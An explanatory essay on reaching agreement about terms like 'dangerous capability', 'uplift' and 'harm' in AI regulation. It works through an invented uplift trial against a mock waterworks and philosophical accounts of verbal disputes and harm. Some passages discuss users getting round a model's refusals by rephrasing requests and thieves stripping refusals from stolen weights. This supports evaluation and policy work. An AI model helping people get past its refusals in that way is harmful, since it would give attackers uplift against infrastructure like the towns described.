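# Reaching agreement on definitions of harm and dangerous capability through structured dialogue

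## What has to be agreed, and what counts as agreement

AI developers, the outside evaluators who test their models, and the regulators who oversee them work with rules that depend on a few terms. If a model has a "dangerous capability", gives "significant uplift" or could cause "severe harm", someone has to file a report, add safeguards, delay a release or pay a penalty. The parties often mean different things by these terms. Structured dialogue is a family of methods for settling these differences through exchanges with set rules on who speaks, in what order, about which question, and how participants revise and record their answers. To judge whether these methods work, we need to say what agreement is, and people use that word for several quite different outcomes.

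### One trial, three verdicts

In an invented case, an outside evaluator wants to know whether a developer's new AI model helps people with no security training break into computer systems. Ninety volunteers each get a day to try to take over the controls of a mock waterworks. Thirty have only a search engine, and 3 succeed. Thirty have the search engine and an older AI model that anyone can download for free, and 9 succeed. The remaining thirty have the search engine and the new model with its refusals switched off, and 12 succeed. The evaluator then tests the version that customers will get, and it refuses 19 out of 20 requests for this kind of help.

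Under the regulator's rule, a developer must give notice and delay release if a model has a dangerous capability. The evaluator, the developer and the regulator all accept the same numbers. But the evaluator thinks this model clearly has such a capability, the developer thinks it clearly doesn't, and the regulator is unsure whether a small town's waterworks is the kind of target the legislators had in mind.

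Harm means damage to people, property, rights or the environment, though the parties disagree about how broadly to apply the word. A town that loses its water for a day has suffered harm, but the regulator is unsure whether that harm is severe. No town has lost its water yet, so the parties are dealing with a hazard, which is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. The parties learn little about risk from the trial because it does not measure how many people would attempt such an attack, how well real waterworks defend themselves, or what damage a successful attack would do.

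A capability is something a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions" to its definition, which matters here because the new model can guide an amateur into the waterworks with its refusals off but mostly will not with them on. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the means of access, the auxiliary tools and the computing budget among the background conditions of any test. Propensity is what a model tends to do, and part of the developer's case rests on it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the two by their use in evaluation, where capabilities are assessed to identify certain hazards and propensities to judge how likely the capabilities are to cause harm. So the evaluator is right that a model may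 be able to do what it refuses to do, and the developer is right that refusals affect risk, though how much depends on how easily a determined user can get round them.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes "uplift studies" as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. The size of the increase depends on the baseline, or starting point. The evaluator has in mind a comparison with the search engine alone, where the new model raises the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent. The developer has in mind a comparison with the free older model, where the rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent. In groups of thirty, that second difference is three people, which chance alone could easily produce.

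Real developers disagree over the same choice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts a baseline fixed at a past date with one that moves as other tools improve, and calls the choice an open question. A fixed baseline provides a consistent standard, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented trial, suppose the limit is a rise of 25 percentage points. The older model added 20 points to what people could do with a search engine, and the new one adds another 10. Neither model crosses the limit on a moving baseline, even though the total rise is 30 points.

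That limit is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which a developer must carry out further assessment or add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but think capability thresholds are the ones evaluators can currently apply with some reliability, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann still listed practical thresholds for unacceptable risk from biological and chemical misuse among the research priorities.

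### Four kinds of definition

An obvious next step for the three parties is to define "dangerous capability". Definitions serve different purposes, and a decisive objection to one kind may not apply to another.

A report of usage is a claim about how people already use a term. *Definition*, a practical handbook by Hitchcock, treats such a report as a hypothesis that evidence can refute. If the developer claims that specialists apply "dangerous capability" only to things no existing tool can do, the evaluator can answer with papers that apply it more widely. Reference works are of limited help. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines hazard, risk and capabilities, but not harm, dangerous capability or baseline. It also includes a warning that it uses "systemic risk" differently from the EU's AI Act.

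A stipulation gives a term a meaning for some purpose. According to *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that meaning need not match earlier use, so a mismatch is no objection to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company framework that defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would meet California's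 threshold but neither of the others. The three definitions are stipulations, so none is false, and each can be judged only by whether it suits its purpose.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an improved replacement for a vague term an "explication". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The new concept has to preserve the uses of the old one that matter for the purpose at hand, and may depart from the rest. Biologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish. The *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his criteria for a replacement: exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness in further work and, once those are met, simplicity. No replacement is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. The regulator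 could therefore use one explication of "dangerous capability" to decide who must report, while the developer uses a stricter one to decide when to lock down its own systems.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many of the old problems came from the vague wording and deserved to disappear with it. His reply is less reassuring in the waterworks case. Suppose the parties explicate "dangerous capability" as a rise of 25 points in the success rate of untrained attackers. This leaves out the worry that a model could do damage with no human attacker involved, which was clear enough under the old wording. The safeguard is to start by using examples to settle which uses of the old term the new one has to keep, a step that Carnap also put first but wrote little about.

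An operational definition names the measurement or test used to decide whether a term applies. In 1927 the physicist P. W. Bridgman gave the idea its most extreme form, claiming that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in *Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). One can use operational definitions without accepting that claim. Hitchcock gives everyday examples, including a ripe melon (sniff it, shake it, press the stem end) and severe depression (a score of 29 to 63 on a standard questionnaire). He writes the depression example with "if" rather than "if and only if" because a person who has never taken the test may still be severely depressed.

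The difference matters a great deal to the developer. Under "if and only if", a low score in the waterworks trial shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Under "if" alone, a high score still shows that the model has the capability, but a low score leaves the question open. The evaluator currently has the stronger argument, since *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Carro and colleagues warn against a related mistake, confusing the criterion with the metric that stands in for it. Evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the metric was a good one.

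The four kinds overlap in practice, and a definition can also be used to take a position on an issue. Hitchcock calls this advocating and counts it as a separate act from reporting and stipulating. The developer's remark about how specialists talk may well both report their usage and advocate a position.

### Four levels of agreement

Parties who say they agree on a definition may have agreed on any of the following:

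1. Wording: they accept the same sentence.
2. Cases: they sort the same examples into those that fall under the term and those that do not.
3. Measurement: they accept the same test, baseline and cut-off as deciding whether it applies.
4. Consequences: they accept the same duties once it does.

This division is the reference's own. The closest published scheme is one that *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts from political science. It moves from the broad range of meanings around a concept to an explicit definition, then to measuring instruments, and then to measurements. The scheme is meant to separate arguments about what a concept should cover from arguments about whether an instrument captures it, so that policymakers and affected groups can join the first kind without being specialists in measurement. It doesn't cover what follows from a measurement, which is often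 what the parties disagree about most in disputes over AI rules.

In the invented case, all three parties readily sign a sentence defining a dangerous capability as the ability to give an untrained person significant uplift towards severe harm. Then the regulator reads out some examples, such as a town having no water for a day or a hospital losing a week of records. The parties disagree at once, because they had meant different things by "severe". Something similar has happened with the companies' published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues find that three developers converge on roughly the same meaning at the lower level of danger, but call the convergence "only textual" and a weaker basis than agreement on something measured. Even a single party can have trouble applying its own wording. In April 2026 Anthropic, which wrote one of those thresholds,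 found it hard to be confident whether a model passed it.

Suppose the three go through the examples and end with the same list, so they agree that a model which lets an amateur cut off a town's water has a dangerous capability. They still disagree about what evidence would show whether this model does so: which baseline to use, whether refusals should be on or off, and who counts as an amateur. A rival laboratory might run the trial with computer science students and get a much higher figure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, and how a reader of the results may have no way of noticing. It proposes that evaluators state the attacker they have in mind in a standard format. They would not need to agree about the threat, but readers could see where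 they disagree.

The developer and the evaluator could also agree on the measurement and still disagree about release. Say they use a search engine as the baseline, turn refusals off and set a limit of 25 points. If the model scores 30, both accept that it has a dangerous capability. The evaluator can still want the release stopped, and the developer can still want to go ahead with refusals on and extra monitoring, without contradicting anything they have agreed. The Frontier Model Forum separates the decision about capability from the decision about what to do with the model. It has one threshold for abilities that could enable extreme harm and another for whether safeguards make it acceptable to deploy or further train a model that has them.

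The parties need not agree on the levels in order. The developer might accept the 25-point limit as a cheap and predictable trigger for a letter to the regulator, while denying that a model above it is dangerous in any serious sense. That may be enough for routine administration, but it is fragile. When the test goes out of date, the parties will have no shared view of what it was for. Consequences also affect agreement at the other levels. If the regulator replaces the letter with a six-month halt, the developer will want to reopen the question of the baseline, so a definition that the parties settled before they knew the penalty may not hold once they learn it.

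### What the parties stand to gain or lose

A definition determines when the developer must report or pause, what it loses by doing so, and how it fares against competitors. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or less checkable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. The evaluator needs results that mean the same thing across laboratories. The regulator needs a threshold that an outsider can check and that will survive a challenge from a company facing a fine. People who might live near the waterworks also have an interest, but they are usually not included in the discussions.

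The main procedures on offer are these:

- Clarification of terms, to find out what each party means by a word.
- Conceptual analysis, to test a proposed definition against examples and counterexamples.
- Discussion of hard cases, to compare judgments on borderline examples and the reasons for them.
- The Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously and may revise.
- Adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree settle on questions or tests that bear on their disagreement.
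- Negotiation of a text, such as a law, a standard or a code of practice.

For the waterworks, clarifying terms is the easiest place to start. The developer and the evaluator both use the word "uplift" but measure it from different baselines, and it is not yet clear how much they would still disagree if each used a separate word.

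## Telling disputes about words from disputes about facts and values

Suppose the evaluator and the developer in the waterworks trial give their two measures of uplift separate names, "uplift over search" and "uplift over free models", and both accept the trial's figure for each. They may then have nothing left to argue about, or they may still disagree about which figure the regulator should act on. Philosophers have a method for telling which is the case, though they disagree about how much it achieves.

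### Verbal disputes

In 1907 the American philosopher William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. A group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what they mean by "go round". The man does if they mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if they mean moving from its front to its side to its back. Once the group sees the distinction, they have nothing left to dispute.

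David Chalmers (2011) generalizes the story in *Verbal Disputes*. He proposes that a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in it and their dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. If it arises only partly from that disagreement, the dispute is partly verbal. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the disputants, since two people who disagree about whether the animal is a squirrel or a mouse can have a factual dispute over James's sentence. Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. The three parties did this when they signed a sentence about "severe harm".

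The obvious remedy is to ask everyone to define their terms. It often fails, since people can use a word competently for years without being able to say what they mean by it. Chalmers's "method of elimination" gets round this because nobody has to produce a definition. It has three steps:

1. Bar the contested word, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms or close relatives.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that forms part of their original dispute.
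3. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly about words, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they find none, it was about words, with an exception for terms so basic that nobody can restate the issue without them.

If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the parties repeat the steps. Chalmers offers the method as a rule of thumb because it depends on people recognising clear cases of real disagreement.

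For disputes about what something is, he recommends a shortcut he calls the "subscript gambit". Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They replace the word with "freedom₁" and "freedom₂". If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, that is their real disagreement. If they agree about everything each kind of freedom can support, they were arguing only about the word. The separate names for uplift work the same way.

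### Safeguards on or off

The evaluator and the developer disagree about whether a model is dangerous if it can help an attacker only when its safeguards are removed. The evaluator says the new model is dangerous because, with its refusals off, it helped amateurs take over the mock waterworks. The developer says it isn't, because no customer will get it in that state. They could argue by analogy for a long time, with the evaluator saying that a gun in a safe is still dangerous and the developer replying that people still visit zoos that keep tigers.

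The regulator bars the words "dangerous", "safe" and "hazardous", and asks each side what it was claiming. The evaluator says that with refusals off, the model gets more untrained people into the controls than a search engine does. The developer has seen the numbers and agrees, but says that the customer version refuses 19 out of 20 requests for this kind of help. The evaluator ran that test and agrees too. Suppose they call a model "dangerous-off" if it gives serious help with its refusals off, and "dangerous-on" if it does so in the version customers get. Both then accept that this model is dangerous-off, but neither has shown that it is dangerous-on. They drop the examples of the gun and the tiger, which only supported rival uses of a word.

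The regulator then asks what each side expects to happen after release. The evaluator thinks a determined amateur would get the refused help within a day by rephrasing the requests. The developer doubts it. They can now see that they disagree about a fact and that the refusal rate doesn't settle it. If each rephrased request had an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough for a working attack, so the parties need another trial with fresh volunteers and the customer version. They also disagree about whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) and remove the refusals, which is also a factual question but much harder to test.

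Whether these factual questions were part of the original dispute depends on why the evaluator called the model dangerous. If it did so because it expected the refusals to fail, good evidence that they hold should change its verdict. If it uses "dangerous" to describe what a model can do with refusals off, no evidence about refusals could change its verdict. In that case the original dispute was wholly verbal, and the parties have found a more useful one about the facts.

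Chalmers's test is, roughly, that a new question is part of an old dispute only if settling the question either way should settle the dispute. Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, a doctoral thesis on the role of words in philosophical debate, objects that this is too strict. The waterworks example supports the objection, because the parties could agree that nobody can persuade the model to comply and still reasonably disagree about the danger, since they disagree about theft.

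Now suppose the parties agree on every forecast. Both estimate a one-in-fifty chance that somebody will get past the safeguards and shut down a real waterworks in the first year. The evaluator thinks the release should wait, and the developer thinks the model's benefits justify going ahead. Further trials won't settle this disagreement, because it is about policy: how much risk a town should bear for benefits that go mostly to other people, and which side should have to prove its case before release.

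### Where restating stops

The parties can try the method again on "should". The evaluator might mean only that the statute requires a delay, and then a lawyer can help. But if the evaluator means that it is wrong to expose people to this risk without their consent, further restatements will use words like "unjust" or "unacceptable", which are no clearer. Chalmers calls a dispute "bedrock" if it is real but nobody can restate it in more basic terms. He argues that running out of other words is not evidence that the dispute was only about words. His candidates for bedrock terms include the moral "ought", "conscious" in the sense of having experiences, and "exists".

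Chalmers thinks people can rarely make this claim plausibly. Two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car are arguing about the word "car". "Dangerous" looks more like "car" than like "ought". If the developer and the evaluator agreed about what the model can do, how likely each outcome is and what ought to follow, it is hard to see what they could still discuss except the word. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock terms, and that a critic could deny that any concepts are more basic than others.

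Parties to a bedrock dispute can still have reasons to offer each other, and Chalmers distinguishes such a dispute from one in which reasons have run out. In the waterworks dispute, they can still argue about consent, cite how regulators treat dams and chemical plants, or ask whether the developer would accept the same risk from a rival's product. But they can't expect better wording to remove the disagreement.

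### When the word is worth fighting over

The regulator's rule attaches duties to the words "dangerous capability", so both sides have good reason to care about what the term covers. Chalmers says that a dispute can be verbal without being *merely* verbal when a law or contract depends on what counts as "murder" or "marriage", or when a word such as "torture" has strong associations.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain such cases as metalinguistic negotiations. In these, people use a word in conflicting ways to argue for how everyone should use it, usually without saying so. If one person says that waterboarding is torture and another says that it isn't, both may be right in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about what should count as torture. On this reading, the evaluator who calls the model dangerous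 understands what the developer means but is arguing that the duties in the rule should apply to models like this one. A mediator can't settle the dispute by saying that the parties merely mean different things, because they still have to decide whether the rule should cover models that are dangerous-off or only those that are dangerous-on.

In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) distinguish several kinds of dispute that a mediator could easily confuse. Some disputes about a word are descriptive, as when the regulator's lawyers ask what the legislators meant by "dangerous capability". Drafting records are good evidence of that, but poor evidence of what the term *should* cover. People can also agree on a word's meaning but disagree about the cut-off, as they do with "tall" or "cold". Disputes about "significant uplift" are of this type, so the parties can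 settle them by agreeing on a number. A number won't help with "dangerous" until they have decided which version of the model to test.

It isn't always clear that a dispute is a negotiation over how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell usually claim only that this reading is plausible. Knoll (2022), who defends their approach in *Negotiating "women"*, acknowledges that speakers may flatly reject that reading. The evaluator, for example, might insist that it is talking about the model, not about vocabulary. Knoll also answers the philosopher Herman Cappelen's objection that speakers of different languages seem to disagree about the same thing, although they can't be negotiating over the same word. This problem is less serious for a regulation, because an English and a German official can negotiate over what should trigger a shared duty even if they use different words for it.

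One way to check whether a dispute is about words is to change the label. Suppose the regulator proposes to replace "dangerous capability" with "Class 2 capability" but keep the same duties. If the developer accepts the change, it was worried about the associations of the word "dangerous". If it objects just as strongly, it was worried about the duties, or it thinks the evaluator is wrong about the model.

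### What happens to everyone else

Vermeulen's main objection to elimination is that it leaves the confusion in place for people outside the conversation. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another uses it for political violence meant to spread fear through a wider community. They argue about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. Barring the word shows them that they don't disagree. But the public debate about terrorism continues in the same unclear terms, and the next two people to join it can become confused in the same way. Similarly, the developer and the evaluator may settle on two excellent labels while every other company still has a rule that uses the term "dangerous capability".

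Vermeulen thinks a survey of ordinary speakers wouldn't solve the problem either. If it found that most people use "terrorism" only for attacks on non-combatants, we would still have to ask whether that category captures what matters morally. Vermeulen therefore recommends a version of Carnap's explication. The parties first say, without using the term, what questions they need it for. They then work out which distinctions matter for those questions, and finally choose labels. Vermeulen thinks labels matter more than people suppose. Even when doctors agree that a patient's brain has stopped working, whether they say "dead" affects whether they turn off the machines. People also find it harder to raise a subject that has no short name.

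Chalmers has a good reply to much of this. He treats what words ought to mean as a real question, which he calls "the ethics of terminology", a phrase from the philosopher Charles Peirce. His example is the astronomers' dispute over whether to call Pluto a planet. Vermeulen recognises the common ground. Elimination also helps prepare for explication, since the regulator can't choose between dangerous-off and dangerous-on until somebody has separated them.

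They do differ over how long people can keep using subscripts. Vermeulen calls them a convenient interim solution and doubts that moral philosophers could use them permanently. Drafters of a regulation have an easier time because they can define both terms and attach a different duty to each, for example a notice to the regulator if a model is dangerous-off and a delay if it is dangerous-on. They also have the authority to set a term's meaning for other people, which two disputants usually lack.

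### Reasons to expect no final agreement

Some philosophers think certain disputes of this kind will never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a sport like skittles in which each team has its own style, such as relying on speed, direction or spin. The champions are whoever plays best, but the sport has no points system and no judges. Each team's supporters call it the true champions, for reasons the others can understand and even respect, and no general principle can decide between them. Gallie thinks "democracy", "art", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in much the same way. In disputes about democracy, people who stress the power to vote governments out and people who stress active participation both draw on part of the democratic tradition.

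He sets out seven conditions. The concept credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept, and their competition plausibly helps to develop what was good in that example. These last two conditions distinguish such concepts from ones that are merely confused.

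"Harm" and "dangerous capability" don't fit these conditions well. Neither term describes an achievement, so both fail the first condition unless we extend it to terms of condemnation. "Safe" fits better, since making a model safe is an achievement and people rank resistance to misuse, reliability and human control differently. But it still falls short, because AI developers and regulators have no example of a safe model that they all defer to.

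*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts to "artificial general intelligence". It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use definitions suited to their own plans and accounts of risk, and that more evidence about capabilities will not make those definitions converge. That may be right, but the different commercial and regulatory implications it describes could produce the same pattern even if the concept is not essentially contested. Gallie himself carefully distinguished essentially contested concepts from plain conflicts of interest.

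Charles Stevenson gave a different reason for pessimism in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). As Plunkett and Sundell summarise his view, an evaluative term has a descriptive part and an emotional charge, and people in a dispute press each other to change the description that goes with the charge. A company that defines a "dangerous" model as one that attacks people without human help can call nearly everything it sells "not dangerous", and the phrase will still sound reassuring. A campaigner who defines it as a model that gives any help to any attacker can make nearly every model sound alarming. Somebody will have a motive to reopen the definition as long as the term's emotional charge is useful.

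*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) introduces the term "glosslighting" for exploiting the ambiguity between technical and everyday senses of a word while appearing scientifically rigorous. The paper counts this as manipulation but says it can be unintentional, since specialists who know what they mean by "learn" or "infer" may not notice how the public hears those words.

Still, people can agree to use a word in one way for one purpose. Gallie says one thing a philosopher might offer is a meaning to which the disputants "might decide henceforward to conform". Plunkett and Sundell add that a speaker may reasonably apply different standards to the same term in different settings. The evaluator can accept that only dangerous-on models face a delay while continuing to argue in public that dangerous-off models are dangerous too.

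The weak point of such an agreement is that people also use emotionally charged words outside the agreed purpose. A headline reporting that the regulator has found a model "dangerous" will not include the definition. A dull label such as "Class 2" reduces the problem, but, as Vermeulen's argument would lead us to expect, outsiders may no longer realise that the rule deals with the danger they are worried about.

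Gallie also considers what happens when people accept that their dispute has no end. They may argue better, because they stop treating their opponents as mad and start treating them as permanent critics worth listening to. Or they may give up on persuasion and turn to force. The second possibility doesn't change his mind, since he thinks people who would turn to force want quick victories anyway. Elsewhere he argues that evidence can have weight even with people it doesn't convert. A facilitator could therefore record which arguments each side found strong, as well as whether anyone changed position.

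### Different kinds of conversation

Parties who agree on what every word means can still talk past each other because they disagree about what kind of conversation they are having. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), classify dialogues by the situation that starts them and the goal they serve. An inquiry starts from a lack of knowledge, and the participants try to establish what is true from premises they have all checked. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each side tries to win the other over using premises the other accepts. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests, and the participants trade concessions until they reach a deal they can all accept.

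Suppose the developer says, "We could accept testing with refusals off if the only consequence is a letter to the regulator." In a negotiation, this is a sensible offer. An evaluator who thinks the discussion is an inquiry will find the offer disgraceful, because the right way to measure a capability can't depend on the penalty. The evaluator replies that the evidence supports testing with refusals off and that it has nothing to trade. The developer, who has offered a concession and got nothing back, concludes that the evaluator is impossible to deal with.

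Suppose the evaluator remarks that a limit of 25 points "might be reasonable". In an inquiry, this is a tentative estimate that the evaluator can revise when new data come in. In a persuasion dialogue, it is a concession that the developer can use in its next argument. In a negotiation, it is an opening bid. If nobody has said which kind of dialogue this is, the developer may accuse the evaluator of going back on its word when the estimate changes.

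Participants can't find this sort of misunderstanding by elimination, because there is no word to bar. They have to say at the start what kind of dialogue they are having, and say so again when they switch to another. Switching is often appropriate. For example, the regulator might hold one session to find out how easily amateurs get past the refusals, then another to negotiate deadlines and penalties. It could mark each statement in the minutes as a finding, an argument or an offer.

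### When clarification should be enough

If these accounts are right, clarification should end a dispute only in fairly narrow circumstances. For example, two evaluators might disagree about whether the model in the waterworks trial is dangerous, when no rule depends on the answer. If they discover that one was thinking of the model with refusals off and the other with refusals on, the dispute should end, because neither has any reason to care whose use of the word prevails. If somebody then decides that calling a model "dangerous" will trigger a six-month halt, the dispute should return even though no fact about the model has changed.

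If the parties disagree about a fact, clarifying their terms should shorten the argument and show them which test to run, but they still have to run it. The remaining question may be what adversarial collaborators call a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind about the main issue. If they disagree about how much risk people ought to bear, clarification could make relations worse, because they can no longer hope that they misunderstood each other. Chalmers, Vermeulen, and Plunkett and Sundell argue for their accounts mostly from examples, many of them invented, so experiments are needed to find out how often real disputes over a term like "harm" would end once the terms were clarified.

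## Defining harm by conceptual analysis

The labels "dangerous-off" and "dangerous-on" help the parties in the waterworks dispute say what a model can do, but not what would count as harm to the town. Philosophers have tried to define harm by conceptual analysis, in which one philosopher proposes a definition, others look for a case where it gives the wrong answer, and the first repairs the definition or abandons it. They have been doing this for more than forty years, long enough to show what the method can achieve.

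People trying to agree on a definition of harm need some idea of what a good one would look like. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, lists seven requirements that the philosopher Ben Bradley proposed. A definition should fit the clear cases, apply to animals and children as well as healthy adults, and explain what all harms have in common. It should not assume that harming is always wrong, or depend on one theory of what makes a life go well. Bradley also wanted harm to be something worth caring about in one's own plans, and something that moral rules could sensibly restrict. Rabenberg accepts the first five requirements but is wary of the last two because, read strictly, they would exclude minor harms.

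### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely held definition is the counterfactual comparative account. An event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. If W₁ is her welfare given the event and W₀ is what her welfare would have been otherwise, then

harm = max(0, W₀ − W₁)

Suppose a patient's welfare is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and her disease will bring it down to 20 if nobody treats her. A surgeon operates and she ends up at 50. The harm is max(0, 20 − 50), which is zero, and she is 30 points better off than she would have been without treatment. If the surgeon had botched the operation and left her at 15, the harm would have been 5.

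A historical account compares her condition with what it was before. On that view even the good operation harmed her, since she went from 60 to 50. This seems wrong, because the disease would have left her much worse off. The view also doesn't count it as harm when a thief steals a drug that would have cured someone's chronic illness, since the victim is no worse off than before. Its defenders include Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a version of it in 1990 but, as Rabenberg notes, had rejected it by 2011.

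Other philosophers avoid comparison and say that to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability. Rabenberg gives two good counterexamples. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm but is not in a bad state. And if a magician replaces your torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when you raise it, he has caused you to be in a bad state but hasn't harmed you.

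### Cases against the counterfactual account

The counterfactual account handles all of these cases, but it has trouble with preemption, where one cause does the damage before another can. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

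The waterworks dispute has the same structure. Suppose an amateur uses the new model to cut off a town's water, but would have done it the same day with the free older model. On the counterfactual account, releasing the new model did the town no harm. The developer relies on this reasoning when it measures uplift relative to the free model. The reasoning is sensible for judging what difference the release made, though it gives a strange answer if we want to know which tool did the damage.

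Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, answers the preemption objection by separating overall harm from harm in some respect. The heart attack can harm Batman in one respect without making him worse off overall. Neil Feit answers that several events can harm someone together, as the heart attack and the cannonball would, since Batman would have lived if neither had happened. *Plural harm* argues that this strategy is fatally flawed and that no version of it is likely to work.

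A second difficulty is that the account seems to count failures to benefit as harms. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, but Hanna thinks it is correct. Hanna argues that the Joker harmed Robin a little by preventing a benefit, and that he did so only by changing Batman's mind. If Batman's change of mind did Robin no harm, then neither did the Joker. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it. Readers who still think that nobody harmed Robin can require that a harm involve some minimum loss, but the same problem arises with larger gifts.

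Neither philosopher can show that the other's reaction to the case is mistaken. Rabenberg admits that his verdicts are only his own and that other people will have different ones.

Even people who agree with Bradley change their verdict when the story changes slightly. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and Batman were the shop assistant, Batman would clearly harm Robin by keeping them. The physical events are the same, but we now compare what happened with a situation in which Robin gets his clubs. Similarly, an American waiter who gets no tip has lost something he counts on, while a waiter in a country without the custom has only missed a bonus. "Otherwise" in the definition has to refer to a particular alternative, but the definition doesn't specify which one.

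More recently, Wingårdh (2026) has argued in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he would not have been. If a mugger had stayed at home, his victim might have walked on safely or been hit by a bus. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) make the related argument that if physical processes are chancy, then on the standard treatment of counterfactuals the value of any event to a person could be anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. A regulator could respond by averaging over the possibilities, but would then have to give up the claim that one definite thing would have happened.

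### Feinberg's wrongful setbacks

The philosopher of law Joel Feinberg wanted a definition of harm that could help decide what the state may punish. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defines harm in this sense as a setback to someone's interests that is also a wrong. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* quotes a passage in which he says that one person wrongs another by conduct that violates the other's right and has no justification or excuse. His definition excludes a shopkeeper's loss of customers to a better shop, because the shopkeeper is not wronged, and a trespass across a field that leaves no trace, because it sets back nobody's interests.

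This deals with the golf clubs example. Robin had no right to a present, so Batman didn't harm him, but a customer who has paid for clubs has a right to them.

The definition breaks Bradley's rule against building wrongness into harm. Bradley has a good reason for the rule, since a boulder that falls on someone does the same harm whether or not somebody pushed it. Feinberg had recognised this in an earlier article, saying that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though not in the usual legal one. The two senses suit different purposes. If a model's error stops the town's pumps and nobody is at fault, a regulator counting incidents should record a harm. A court deciding who must pay also has reason to ask whether anyone was wronged.

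Feinberg's definition also makes it harder to use harm as an independent test of what the law should forbid. If harm has to be a wrong, and a wrong violates somebody's right, we can't judge whether someone has been harmed until we know what rights people have. Parties who disagree about a town's rights can't settle the matter by asking whether a release would harm the town, since their answers will depend on their views about those rights. Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that no conception of harm, with or without moral content, makes plausible John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

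### Should we drop the concept?

Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should replace it with better-behaved notions. He thought that the counterexamples to the comparative account looked fatal and that no rival account had been widely accepted.

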